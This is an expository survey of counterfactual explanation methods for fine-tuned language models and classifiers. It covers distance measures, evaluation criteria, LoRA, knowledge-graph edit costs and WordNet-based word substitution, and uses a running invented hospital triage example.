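# Counterfactual explanations for fine-tuned large language models using knowledge graphs

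## What a counterfactual explanation, a fine-tuned model and a knowledge graph are

A counterfactual explanation accounts for one output of a model by naming a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their recurring example, a bank's system refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 a year but would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. She can check, contest or act on this explanation without knowing how the system works internally.

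Researchers now want the same kind of explanation for large language models, including those fine-tuned, or trained further, on material from one field. This is harder with text because a sentence can change in countless ways, most of which produce nonsense or change the subject, whereas an income can only go up or down. A knowledge graph, which stores facts about a field as labelled links between things, is one way to organise the possible changes. Few researchers have combined counterfactual explanations, fine-tuned models and knowledge graphs. The main attempt is CFFTLLMExplainer, a method that *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals* (Wang, Chen and Kabir, 2025) applies to a model trained on facts about bioinformatics tools.

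In an invented example, a hospital trains a language model to sort patient notes into *urgent* and *not urgent*. The model labels one note *urgent*: "Man, 58, chest pain since morning, sweating, on warfarin" (warfarin is a blood thinner). The label might have been *not urgent* if the note had said "knee" instead of "chest".

### The definition

Call the note $x$ and the model $f$, so that $f(x)$ is the model's output for the note. The standard definition is then

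$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

The alternative input $x'$ is any changed version of the note, and the distance $d(x, x')$ grows as the two notes become less alike. The "subject to" condition excludes every alternative still labelled *urgent*, and "arg min" selects the remaining one with the smallest distance. This is the counterfactual, $x^{*}$. Several alternatives may tie for the smallest distance.

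*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the definition in this form, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text. Wachter and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which fixes a wanted output $y'$ in advance. They minimise $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, raising the weight $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. The two versions amount to the same thing when there are only two labels, but not when there are ten hospital departments to choose from, because "anything but cardiology" and "orthopaedics" are different requests.

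The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance function $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year marks from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the nearest hypothetical student with an average predicted mark. When they used plain squared distance and restricted race to its two permitted values, they got grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which no student has. When they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the grade averages fell between 2.6 and 3.5.

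The usual measure for text is edit distance, the number of words or characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Kalyvas and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from one. If edits are counted in words, swapping "chest" for "knee" in the nine-word note gives a score of 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. The drawback is that edit distance ignores meaning, so swapping "chest" for "violin" gives the same score.

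Nobody can search every possible note, so in practice "nearest" means the nearest of those tried. Usually a program swaps words and reruns the model after each swap. Some researchers ask the model to write the changed note, which is called a self-generated counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out that researchers then need to test this note in a fresh conversation, so that the model's earlier answer cannot affect the new one.

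If the smallest change that would alter a decision includes a change to the person's race, the decision depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show whether race mattered, because it covers only some of the decision's dependencies.

### Adversarial examples and importance scores

If somebody misspells "chest" as "chets" and the label flips to *not urgent*, the misspelled text satisfies the formula at a tiny distance, but a nurse would see the same patient with the same pain. An adversarial example is an input altered to change the output, where a person would not notice the alteration or think it relevant. The same computation finds both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and Wachter and colleagues describe an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

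Freiesleben disagrees, and his argument is good. A model that is always right still has counterfactuals, since some nearby note deserves the other label, but it has no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example, unlike a counterfactual, has to be misclassified. Distinguishing "knee" from "chets" therefore requires a judgement about the right answer, which the formula does not include. An engineer may still want to know about "chets", because it exposes a dependence on spelling. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, instead distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples by whether the changed features mean anything to people.

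The more familiar kind of explanation scores each word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the most common version, which gives each token (a word or piece of a word) one number for its estimated importance to the output. Such scores leave out information that a counterfactual supplies. A toy rule from *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this, with the hospital's words in place of the original variables. The rule gives a note 0.4 points for chest pain, 0.1 for sweating and 0.1 for warfarin, and labels it *urgent* at 0.5 or more.

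The note scores 0.6 points. Deleting either "sweating" or "warfarin" leaves 0.5, which is still *urgent*. Deleting both leaves 0.4 and flips the label, as does deleting only "chest pain". A second patient has chest pain and sweating but doesn't take warfarin, so his note scores 0.5. Deleting "sweating" alone flips the label of his note, even though the word adds 0.1 points in both notes.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) illustrates this with a refused loan. Income and loan amount may have the largest weights, but the weights don't show whether the applicant must change one, both, or something else as well. A feature with a large weight may not affect the decision at all. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation more loosely than the formula above, as any set of inputs where changing the whole set flips the decision and changing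 only part of it does not. The first note then has two explanations, "chest pain" and the pair "sweating, warfarin", whereas the formula allows only "chest pain" if distance is the number of deleted items.

The choice of explanation method can change which features appear most important. Mothilal and colleagues applied several methods to a model that predicts hospital admission from more than 200 features. DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked triage features highest. Of two scoring methods, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest and SHAP ranked demographics highest. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third flipped the predicted label more often than changing the one it ranked first.

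### Five tests on one note

Validity, or flip rate, is the share of proposed alternative inputs that change the model's output when tested. Minimality is how close an alternative input is to the nearest one that would change the output, under a stated distance measure. Plausibility is whether the alternative could occur in the field it describes. Faithfulness is whether the explanation correctly states what the output depends on. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps people predict, judge or use the model better.

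An alternative can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the hospital's model responds only to the word "chest" and to how recent the complaint is.

| Alternative note, with any comment shown to the reader | Label | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman, 24, wants more hay fever tablets" | not urgent | validity | minimality: almost every word differs |
| "Man, 58, chest ache since morning, sweating, on warfarin" | urgent | minimality: one word, as cheap as any change that works | validity |
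| "Man, 58, chest pain since 1890, sweating, on warfarin" | not urgent | validity, minimality | plausibility |
| "Woman, 58, knee pain since morning, sweating, on warfarin"; comment: "sex and complaint mattered" | not urgent | plausibility | faithfulness: changing the sex alone does nothing |
| "Man, 58, knee pain since morning, sweating, on warfarin"; comment: "the word 'chest' mattered" | not urgent | faithfulness | usefulness, for a nurse who already knew |
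| The same knee note; comment: "heart trouble mattered" | not urgent | usefulness | faithfulness |

The row about the patient's sex is based on an example from Freiesleben, where an alternative loan application needlessly changes the applicant's gender, which makes gender look like a cause of the refusal. The comment in the last row is false because the model responds to the word "chest". Nurses who believe the comment will still predict most labels correctly, because most notes about heart trouble contain that word.

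Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a more extreme case in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights help people make better decisions because highlighted punctuation signals an error, but every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. Better user performance is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

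Programs can count flips and edits, but plausibility is harder to measure automatically. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, estimates how likely an alternative is given the distribution of real data. For text, *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a sentence is to a language model, in this case GPT-2. Perplexity favors fluent English, but a fluent phrase can still be implausible. Ruling out "chest pain since 1890" for a 58-year-old man requires knowledge of human lifespans. On usefulness, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) argues that neither flip rate nor text similarity shows whether people can anticipate the model's behavior. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025)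 tests this directly by measuring how well an explanation lets readers infer the model's output on related inputs.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate "faithfulness". Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and Sun uses the word in much the same way.

### When the output is free text

The condition $f(x') \neq f(x)$ works for labels but is unreliable for generated text. If the hospital's model writes a recommendation, two runs on the same note may produce "Send to the emergency department" and "Needs emergency care now". The texts differ, so the condition holds, even though the note and the meaning of the recommendation are the same.

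In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and had a classifier score the mood of each story. Most stories were negative and some were positive. Without "horrible", the average score rose above zero, but many stories were still negative. To handle this variation, they run each prompt many times, combine the scores and check whether the combined score crosses a threshold. The user has to choose how to combine the scores. An average suits the dog stories, but the share of toxic answers works better for a prompt that yields toxic text in 3 or 4 per cent of runs.

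Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, write the general version. In place of "the label differs" they require

$$g\big(x, f(x), f(x')\big) \geq \delta$$

where $g$ is any score of the change that means something to the user and $\delta$ is the least change that counts. There are three main ways to build $g$.

A program can extract a fixed set of items from each answer, such as the department, the tests and the drugs, and compare the sets. This ignores differences in wording, as intended, but it also ignores anything the set leaves out. For example, if the program extracts only drug names, it treats "give aspirin" and "do not give aspirin" as the same.

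A program can also measure how similar the two answers are. A strict method counts them as the same only if each implies the other, but *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives cases where this fails because one answer adds a correct detail. The alternative turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding) and compares the lists. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested both kinds of method against people's groupings of answers. The methods agreed with people on roughly eight or nine pairs in ten, so some apparent changes in an answer will be measurement errors.

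Alternatively, a human or model judge can compare the answers. Luss and colleagues use one model to score whether the new answer contradicts the old one, and another to score which answer is more helpful. A judge can catch the missing "not" before "aspirin", but if the judge is a model, its mistakes also need checking.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples from one task or field. The hospital might use a few thousand old notes, each with the label a nurse gave it. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are big tables of numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

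Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way, which is now widespread. They freeze each original matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, so their product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$ and can be added to it. The rank $r$ is small, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. Together, $A$ and $B$ form a LoRA adapter. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 16,777,216 numbers in that matrix, while the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

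Hu and colleagues start $B$ at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model before training. Subtracting the update after training recovers the base model, so anyone explaining fine-tuning can always compare the two. The small number of trained values is a poor guide to how much the behaviour changed, because the update acts on every input that passes through the matrix.

### Two questions, and two places for a fact

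An explanation of why a fine-tuned model gave a particular answer concerns only that model. It does not settle what fine-tuning changed, which is a difference between the model before and after fine-tuning.

Suppose the hospital's model labels "Man, 58, bumped head, on warfarin" *urgent*, but *not urgent* when "on warfarin" is removed. The comparison explains the model's answer, but not whether the dependence on warfarin came from fine-tuning. To find that out, one has to run the base model on both versions of the note. If its label also flips, the dependence existed before fine-tuning. If it answers *not urgent* both times, fine-tuning made the difference. However, a base model may reply with a rambling paragraph instead of a label, and the difference in format can then be mistaken for a difference in what the output depends on. Wang and colleagues try to explain the effect of fine-tuning,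 which is harder than explaining the answer alone.

It also matters whether a fact, such as that warfarin thins the blood, comes from the model's weights or from the prompt. The weights may hold it from the original training or from fine-tuning, while the prompt may include it because, for instance, a search program fetched it from a drug database. Editing the input changes only the prompt. If someone deletes the sentence about warfarin and the answer stays the same, either the fact did not matter or the weights supplied it anyway. Wang and colleagues work with both sources, since they turn a graph's facts into training examples for the adapter and also study the model with the graph as its input.

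### What a knowledge graph adds

A knowledge graph is a set of things (nodes) and labelled relations between them (edges). One fact is a triple of subject, relation and object:

- (warfarin, is a, anticoagulant)
- (warfarin, interacts with, aspirin)
- (chest pain, symptom of, heart attack)

Most graphs also give each node a type, such as drug, symptom or disease, and each edge a relation type. Wang and colleagues' graph, BioToolKG, has eight node types and fourteen relation types. Types rule out some nonsensical triples. For example, if "symptom of" can only run from a symptom to a disease, then (aspirin, symptom of, warfarin) cannot enter the graph.

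Chains of "is a" triples form a concept hierarchy. For example, warfarin and apixaban are anticoagulants, paracetamol is a painkiller, and anticoagulants and painkillers are both drugs. Apixaban is two steps from warfarin, through "anticoagulant", and paracetamol is four steps away, through "anticoagulant", "drug" and "painkiller".

A graph can have three roles in a counterfactual explanation, each tied to a different part of the formula. It can list the permitted changes, which narrows the range of $x'$. For example, if a program may replace a body part only with another body part from the graph, "knee" is allowed but "chets" and "violin" are not. However, a gap in the graph rules out a change that could really happen.

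The graph can also define the distance $d$. Edit distance treats replacing warfarin with apixaban and replacing it with paracetamol as equal, since each changes one word. Counting steps in the graph's hierarchy makes the second distance twice as large, which is closer to how a doctor would see it. These distances depend on how finely the graph's makers divided each branch. In both uses, the graph stays outside the model, which receives an ordinary note.

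The graph can also be the input $x$ itself. The hospital could give its model the patient's record as triples, (patient, has symptom, chest pain) and (patient, takes, warfarin), then delete one and run the model again. CFFTLLMExplainer takes this approach. It gives every node and edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep, and searches for a version of the graph that differs greatly in meaning after few removals. The explanation consists of the deleted nodes and triples, which are easy to read. But a deletion removes a fact only from the input, so the model may still give the same answer using a copy of the fact stored in its weights.

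## Pricing changes by their distance in a concept hierarchy

*Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of counterfactual explanation that uses a knowledge graph to weight every change. The paper applies the method to image classifiers and a model that detects COVID-19 from recorded coughs, and involves no language models or fine-tuning. The method still applies to text because it compares descriptions of the inputs rather than pixels.

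### Real items and permitted edits

The method needs an "explanation dataset", a collection of real items that each have a description in a knowledge graph. If the item is a photograph, the description lists the things in it and how they relate, for example that an animal is in a forest. The classifier receives only the photograph. Descriptions can come from experts, existing annotations or a program that extracts objects and relations. A hospital could build such a dataset from old patient notes by linking the phrases in each note to concepts in a medical graph.

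To explain why the classifier did not put item $a$ in class $C$, a program looks for another real item, $c$, that the classifier does put in $C$. It also finds the edits that would turn the description of $a$ into the description of $c$. Each edit replaces, deletes or inserts one concept or one relation. The explanation is the cheapest combination:

$$(c^{*}, E^{*}) = \arg\min_{c,\,E} \sum_{e \in E} \text{cost}(e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) = C \ \text{ and } \ E \text{ turns } G_a \text{ into } G_c$$

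Here $G_a$ and $G_c$ are the two descriptions and $E$ is the set of edits. The condition $f(c) = C$ applies to another existing item, whereas the standard definition requires the model to give a different output for a changed version of the original.

Dervakos and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts photographs into wild and domestic animals. It labels a photograph of an animal in a forest "wild" and one of an animal in a bedroom "domestic". Replacing "forest" with "bedroom" is the only edit needed to make the descriptions match, so it is the explanation.

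### What an edit costs

The penalty for replacing one concept with another is the number of steps between them in the "is a" hierarchy, counted as in the earlier example of warfarin and apixaban. In the paper's example, replacing "cat" with "mammal" has a penalty of 1, with "dog" 2 and with "ant" 4, because the path to "ant" goes up through "mammal" to "animal" and down through "insect". The same rule applies to relations, which have their own hierarchy.

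Inserting or deleting a concept costs its distance from the top of the hierarchy, the node above all others. If "animal" is one step below the top and "cat" is three, inserting "animal" costs 1 and inserting "cat" costs 3, so adding a specific concept costs more than adding a general one. Users can also set costs by hand. For descriptions of people, Dervakos and colleagues suggest an infinite cost for replacing "old" with "young", since people can't become younger.

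The same rule can score a change to the hospital note "Man, 58, chest pain since morning, sweating, on warfarin". In a hierarchy invented for illustration, chest pain and limb pain are kinds of pain, and knee pain is a kind of limb pain. A rash is a skin complaint. Pain, skin complaints and sweating are symptoms, and "symptom" is one step below the top.

| Edit to the note | Path | Cost |
|---|---|---|
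| Replace "chest pain" with "pain" | chest pain → pain | 1 |
| Replace "chest pain" with "knee pain" | chest pain → pain → limb pain → knee pain | 3 |
| Replace "chest pain" with "rash" | chest pain → pain → symptom → skin complaint → rash | 4 |
| Delete "chest pain" | chest pain → pain → symptom → top | 3 |

Deleting the chest pain counts as the same size of change as moving it to the knee. If the graph's makers had placed "knee pain" directly under "pain", the move would count as 2 steps and would be chosen instead, even though the patient and the model would be the same. The number of steps is also a poor guide to medical importance. Jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack, but in a hierarchy sorted by body part it is just another type of pain. Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge that path length is not necessarily the best measure of similarity.

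Weighting all changes equally avoids some of these problems but creates others. *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sieger, Heindorf and colleagues, 2023) counts every added or removed fact as 1. Its classifier is a readable logical rule, such as "a mother is a female who has a child". For a woman with a child, removing either fact changes the answer and counts as 1, so the two explanations tie. The method breaks ties by likeliness, preferring the edited person who most resembles people in the knowledge base who don't satisfy the rule.

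Prices can also determine whether the program finds any explanation. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies graph neural networks, which take a graph as input and here assign a class to each node. In its example, a model approves a loan for anyone with an income above 5 and more than 3 links to other people. Alice has an income of 6 and exactly 3 links, so the model rejects her. Removing links can't change that, so a method that only deletes links can't find an explanation. CFFTLLMExplainer is also limited to deletions.

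Zhang and colleagues used Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations, to measure the effect of raising the price of adding a link. They gave their program a budget of 20 and fixed the price of removing a link at 1. The program flipped about 70 per cent of predictions when the price of an addition was 15 or less, 54 per cent when it was 20, and 42 per cent when it was 21 and no addition fitted the budget.

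### From single edits to whole descriptions

The graph edit distance between two graphs is the lowest total edit cost of turning one into the other. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the running time of known exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the graphs. The difficulty is matching the nodes of one graph to the nodes of the other. Two descriptions with ten objects each allow 3,628,800 one-to-one pairings, even before counting insertions and deletions. The program also has to compare every pair of items in the dataset, which means about 125,000 comparisons for 500 items.

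Dervakos and colleagues therefore simplify the graphs by treating each relation as a property of the object it starts from. A picture of a cat eating a fish in water becomes three sets: {cat, eats fish}, {fish, in water} and {water}. A standard matching algorithm pairs the concepts in one set with those in another at the lowest total cost. A second round of matching then pairs the sets. This is much faster because the algorithm no longer has to keep all the links between objects consistent.

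The simplified method loses information. If the picture shows one fish in a bowl and another on a plate, "eats fish" does not record which one the cat is eating. In *Structure Your Data*, Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) point out more serious losses. The method can treat a photograph of one cyclist as equivalent to one of dozens. It can also miss that a rider is not wearing the helmet in the picture, partly because Dervakos and colleagues left relations out of some of their experiments. In a patient note, a list containing "patient", "father" and "heart attack" does not record who had the heart attack.

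Dimitriou and colleagues keep the whole graph and still weight each edit by distance in the concept hierarchy, but they train a graph neural network to estimate the edit distances between graphs. The network turns each graph into a list of numbers, so that graphs a short edit distance apart get similar lists. For training, they compute the distances for about half of the pairs with a fast approximate algorithm. To explain an item, the program picks the most similar graph in the target class and computes the edits for that pair alone.

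The network clearly outperformed the simplified method on photographs of birds. It selected the item with the lowest edit distance in 19 per cent of cases, against 2 per cent, and its explanations averaged 10.5 edits instead of 11.7. On everyday scenes the two methods were almost level, at 25 per cent each for scenes with many relations and 21 against 20 per cent for randomly chosen ones. Where they selected different scenes, the network's had an edit distance 3 to 5 per cent lower. Training the network took 13 to 29 per cent less time than computing every distance, and each later lookup took a fraction of a second.

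### Does meaning separate an explanation from an attack?

Browne and Swift provide the argument for working with concepts. They ask why the same computation seems to explain a model when it produces a counterfactual explanation, but to expose a baffling fault when it produces an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many variables, and that the resulting images did not come from any possible world.

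Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, and even a change that concentrated explained nothing. Adversarial images also keep working after someone prints them and photographs the print, so they can occur in the world. Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the changed quantities mean, and that "there can be no explanation without semantics". People understand what it means to earn £15,000 more, but not what it means for one pixel to be redder.

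This leaves two options. One is to find meaning inside the network. Browne and Swift imagine an explanation that an image would have been classified as a car if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active, but they note that most units have no such clear meaning. The other is to describe the inputs in meaningful terms. Dervakos and colleagues cite the argument as grounds for doing this with a knowledge graph.

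Freiesleben objects that meaningful inputs do not prevent attacks. In one of his examples, a loan applicant gets approval by claiming two more pets than she has. "Number of pets" is as easy to understand as income, but the change is a trick. He also cites researchers who produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images without using high-level concepts. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes doing this with either a model trained to resist adversarial changes or a generative model that keeps the search among realistic images.

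Graph models allow a partial test, because each edit adds or removes a link that a person can read. Zhang and colleagues take the links that an attack method proposes to add, combine them with existing links that could be removed, and search for a small set of edits that flips the prediction. Their program penalises large numbers of edits and abrupt changes to the network's structure. On Cora, it flipped 72 per cent of predictions with 1.6 edits on average, while two ordinary attack methods flipped 53 per cent and used all five permitted edits. In a comparison that replaced the attack's proposals with random links, the program's flip rate fell from 69 to 46 per cent. Links chosen to fool a model can therefore be a good starting point for explaining it, which fits Browne and Swift's view.

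The same experiment appears to show that the explanations are still more plausible than the attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the explanations scored 0.75 and the two attacks 0.13 and 0.10. But the score measures only how much the edits change the number of links per node and the clustering of its neighbours, so an edit that makes an old paper cite a newer one could score well. Using all five edits also tends to lower the score, whatever the edits are. On an artificial network, two explanation methods scored 0.07 and 0.08, below both attacks. On a much larger citation network the gap was smaller, with the attacks at 0.58 and 0.62 and the explanations at 0.73. The results do not test Freiesleben's criterion that an adversarial example must be misclassified, because the paper's "misclassification rate" counts any change from the model's earlier prediction, right or wrong.

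Dervakos and colleagues asked what would turn a photograph classified as a bedroom into a "playhouse", and the answer was to add a child. The photograph with the child also shows a bedroom, so the classifier got it wrong. The edit is small and one anyone can understand, yet it counts as adversarial by Freiesleben's criterion. Measuring changes by meaning makes a model's mistakes easier to understand but does not rule them out, and someone who knows the right answer must still decide whether a changed label is a mistake.

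### Running the model on the edited input

The example of the forest and the bedroom shows the method's main weakness. The explanation is that the classifier would have labelled the first animal domestic if it had been in a bedroom. Dervakos and colleagues concede that they cannot know this, because they cannot edit the photograph and run the classifier on the result. They know only that the classifier gives the label "domestic" to a different photograph that shows a bedroom. The two photographs may also differ in lighting, camera angle or the size of the animal, none of which the descriptions record.

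An explanation that points to a real item is plausible because the item exists. Dervakos and colleagues also describe their explanations as guaranteed to be valid, but that guarantee applies to the other photograph, not to the edits. The method does not identify which edits matter. In tests by Dimitriou and colleagues, explanations of everyday scenes averaged between 12 and 20 edits, some of which may have had no effect on the classifier.

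In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) add the missing step for images. They take the edits scored using the hierarchy, apply them one at a time with an image generator, and rerun the classifier after each. They stop when the label changes, which may happen before every edit has been made. They also criticise earlier work for assuming that a classifier relies on the same concepts as people do. If the label stays the same after every edit, that assumption may be false. However, if the generator paints a blob that resembles a bus and the label changes, nobody can tell whether the classifier recognised a bus or reacted to the altered pixels.

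Text mostly avoids this obstacle, because a program can replace "chest" with "knee" without changing any other character. Suppose the hospital's archive contains the note "Man, 61, knee pain since yesterday, on warfarin", which the model labels *not urgent*, and the descriptions record only symptoms and drugs. With the invented hierarchy, the edits are replacing "chest pain" with "knee pain" (3) and deleting "sweating" (2), for a total of 5. The method of Dervakos and colleagues would report both edits.

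Rerunning the model can shorten that list. Under the toy rule from earlier, in which chest pain gets most of the points, moving the pain to the knee is enough to flip the label, so the program can drop the edit about sweating. But the model might have labelled the archived note *not urgent* because of the words "since yesterday". In that case neither edit would flip the original, and the rerun would show that the explanation is false.

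Sieger and colleagues can make this kind of check because their classifier works directly on the facts they edit. In ordinary text, deleting a concept can leave a broken sentence, and a language model asked to repair the sentence may change something else. The edited note is also no longer a real one, so someone has to judge again whether it is plausible.

### Errors and gaps in the graph

Dervakos and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it depends on the explanation dataset. They counted which concepts the edits most often added or removed when turning bedrooms into veterinarians' offices. "Kitchen" was among the most common removals because some of the bedrooms were in studio apartments with a kitchen in view. To check whether such patterns came from the classifier or from their choice of photographs, they repeated the analysis on a second collection and got similar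 results.

They report no such check for the cough classifier, where one of the most common edits was to change the person's sex. The classifier's training data may explain this, since 42 per cent of the women in it had COVID-19 and only 27 per cent of the men. But nobody tested this explanation by changing the sex of a voice in a recording and running the classifier again. The results for symptoms are harder to interpret because "symptom" is described in the text as the most frequent insertion but has a score of −1.298 in the accompanying table. By the paper's own formula, that score means the edits usually removed it.

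Relations are especially prone to error. Dervakos and colleagues found that Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs, recorded a relation in one picture and omitted it in similar ones, so they used a program to extract relations instead. Dimitriou and colleagues did the same and traced some uninformative, generic edits to the program's mistakes. They left the effect of poor annotations to future work.

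In the hospital, rerunning the model would catch only some faults. If the program that links notes to the graph overlooks "on warfarin" in the archived note, the explanation will include an instruction to delete warfarin, and a rerun without that edit will show that it is unnecessary. If the graph wrongly lists apixaban as a painkiller, replacing warfarin with it counts as a change of 4 instead of 2, and the program may choose a more distant note as the nearest. A rerun won't catch this error because the label still flips. If the graph has no concept for "crushing", as in "crushing chest pain", the program will never try removing that word, even if the model's answer depends on it.

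## Swapping words in classified text with the help of WordNet

A program can edit a text and rerun the model on the result, which Dervakos and colleagues could not do with photographs. *Optimal and efficient text counterfactuals using Graph Neural Networks* (Lymperopoulos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) does this for two classifiers. One labels film reviews positive or negative and is correct on 95.9 per cent of test texts. The other sorts newsgroup posts into six topics and is correct on 85.3 per cent. Both are fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. The method replaces words in the text with words from WordNet, a database of English that groups words by meaning and links them by relations such as "is a" and "opposite of".

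This work uses a graph, WordNet, to help swap words in a text, then reruns a fine-tuned language model on the edited text. It does not compare the fine-tuned classifiers with the original RoBERTa-large, so it explains their answers but not what fine-tuning changed. WordNet covers general vocabulary rather than the facts of one field.

RoBERTa-large is small by today's standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a larger model. Researchers who edit words to explain larger models have not used a graph. Kalyvas and colleagues ask the model itself to write the edited text, and Goethals and colleagues delete words from prompts to LLaMA and OLMo models. One of their prompts, about "the Tinker Bell school of foreign policy", led LLaMA to write something toxic in 6 out of 100 runs. Deleting "foreign" reduced that to 0, but so did deleting "the" or "of". Some of these drops may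 be due to chance, and knowing that "of" mattered does little to help a reader understand the output.

### Pairing each word with a replacement

Lymperopoulos and colleagues first collect either every word from the whole set of texts or only certain parts of speech, such as adjectives and adverbs for film reviews and nouns for newsgroup posts. The possible replacements are the collected words or their antonyms in WordNet.

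Each possible pair then gets a weight, which is the similarity of the two words in WordNet's "is a" hierarchy:

$$s(u, v) = \frac{1}{1 + \text{steps between } u \text{ and } v}$$

A word compared with itself scores 1. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, the manual for the software that computes this score, gives 0.2 for "dog" and "cat", which are four steps apart. A program then assigns every collected word $w_i$ its own replacement $r_i$ so that the total weight is as small as possible:

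$$\min_{r_1, \dots, r_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(w_i, r_i) \quad \text{with all } r_i \text{ different and } r_i \neq w_i$$

Because the weight is a similarity, the most dissimilar pairs have the smallest total. Weighting changes by their distance in a concept hierarchy does the opposite, giving nearby concepts the smallest weights. This step uses WordNet to find contrasting words and does not limit how much the meaning changes. Only a later step limits that change, by restricting the number of swaps.

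Close replacements can also fail to explain anything about a model's prediction. *Why Are You Wrong?* (2025) explains a model that matches descriptions to 3D objects, and one of its strategies swaps words for synonyms. A large portion of the swaps were "has" for "have" and "legs" for "leg".

But the most dissimilar word is often not the opposite. Take an invented review, "The film is a triumph and a joy", with three candidate replacements: "sorrow", "defeat" and "failure". In an invented hierarchy, joy and sorrow are emotions, and success and failure are outcomes. A triumph is a kind of success and a defeat is a kind of failure. Emotions and outcomes meet only at the top. The weights are then:

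| | sorrow | defeat | failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **joy** | 1/3 (2 steps) | 1/6 (5 steps) | 1/5 (4 steps) |
| **triumph** | 1/6 (5 steps) | 1/5 (4 steps) | 1/4 (3 steps) |

There are six ways to give the two words different replacements. A person would probably choose "sorrow" for "joy" and "defeat" for "triumph", for a total of 0.53. The program chooses "defeat" for "joy" and "sorrow" for "triumph", for a total of 0.33. Joy and sorrow are opposites because they are both emotions, which also places them close together in the hierarchy, so the program does not pair them. The same could happen in a real run, since Lymperopoulos and colleagues link the words densely and describe no rule restricting a word to its own antonyms.

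Standard assignment algorithms find the exact minimum in reasonable time even with thousands of words, when trying every combination would be impossible. Lymperopoulos and colleagues also train a graph neural network to imitate these algorithms. They generate random tables of weights, solve each one exactly, and train the network to predict whether each pair belongs to the solution. On film reviews, the network cut the running time from 4 hours 10 minutes to 3 hours 18 minutes, but the flip rate fell from 89.2 to 86.1 per cent. Restricting the swaps to adjectives and adverbs cut the running time to 32 minutes, with a flip rate of 86.2 per cent.

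### Choosing which swaps to make

The result so far is a list of pairs for the whole collection. A beam search then selects the swaps for each text. It tries single swaps, keeps the few most promising versions and extends each of those with another swap. It stops when the label flips or after ten swaps.

Suppose the classifier gives the invented review a 98 per cent chance of being positive. Replacing "triumph" with "sorrow" lowers this to 60 per cent, and replacing "joy" with "defeat" lowers it to 40 per cent. The second swap flips the label, so the search stops, and the explanation is that the review would have been classified as negative with "defeat" in place of "joy".

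"Promising" can mean that the edited text still reads fluently, or that the classifier's probability for the original label has dropped a lot. Lymperopoulos and colleagues call the second the contrastive score. The choice matters a great deal. With the fluency score, the graph neural network version flipped 86.1 per cent of film reviews and changed 12 per cent of their words. With the contrastive score, it flipped 92.7 per cent and changed 1 per cent. (The figure of 12 per cent is hard to square with a limit of ten swaps, which would be 5 per cent of a 200-word review. Perhaps one swap replaces a word everywhere it occurs.)

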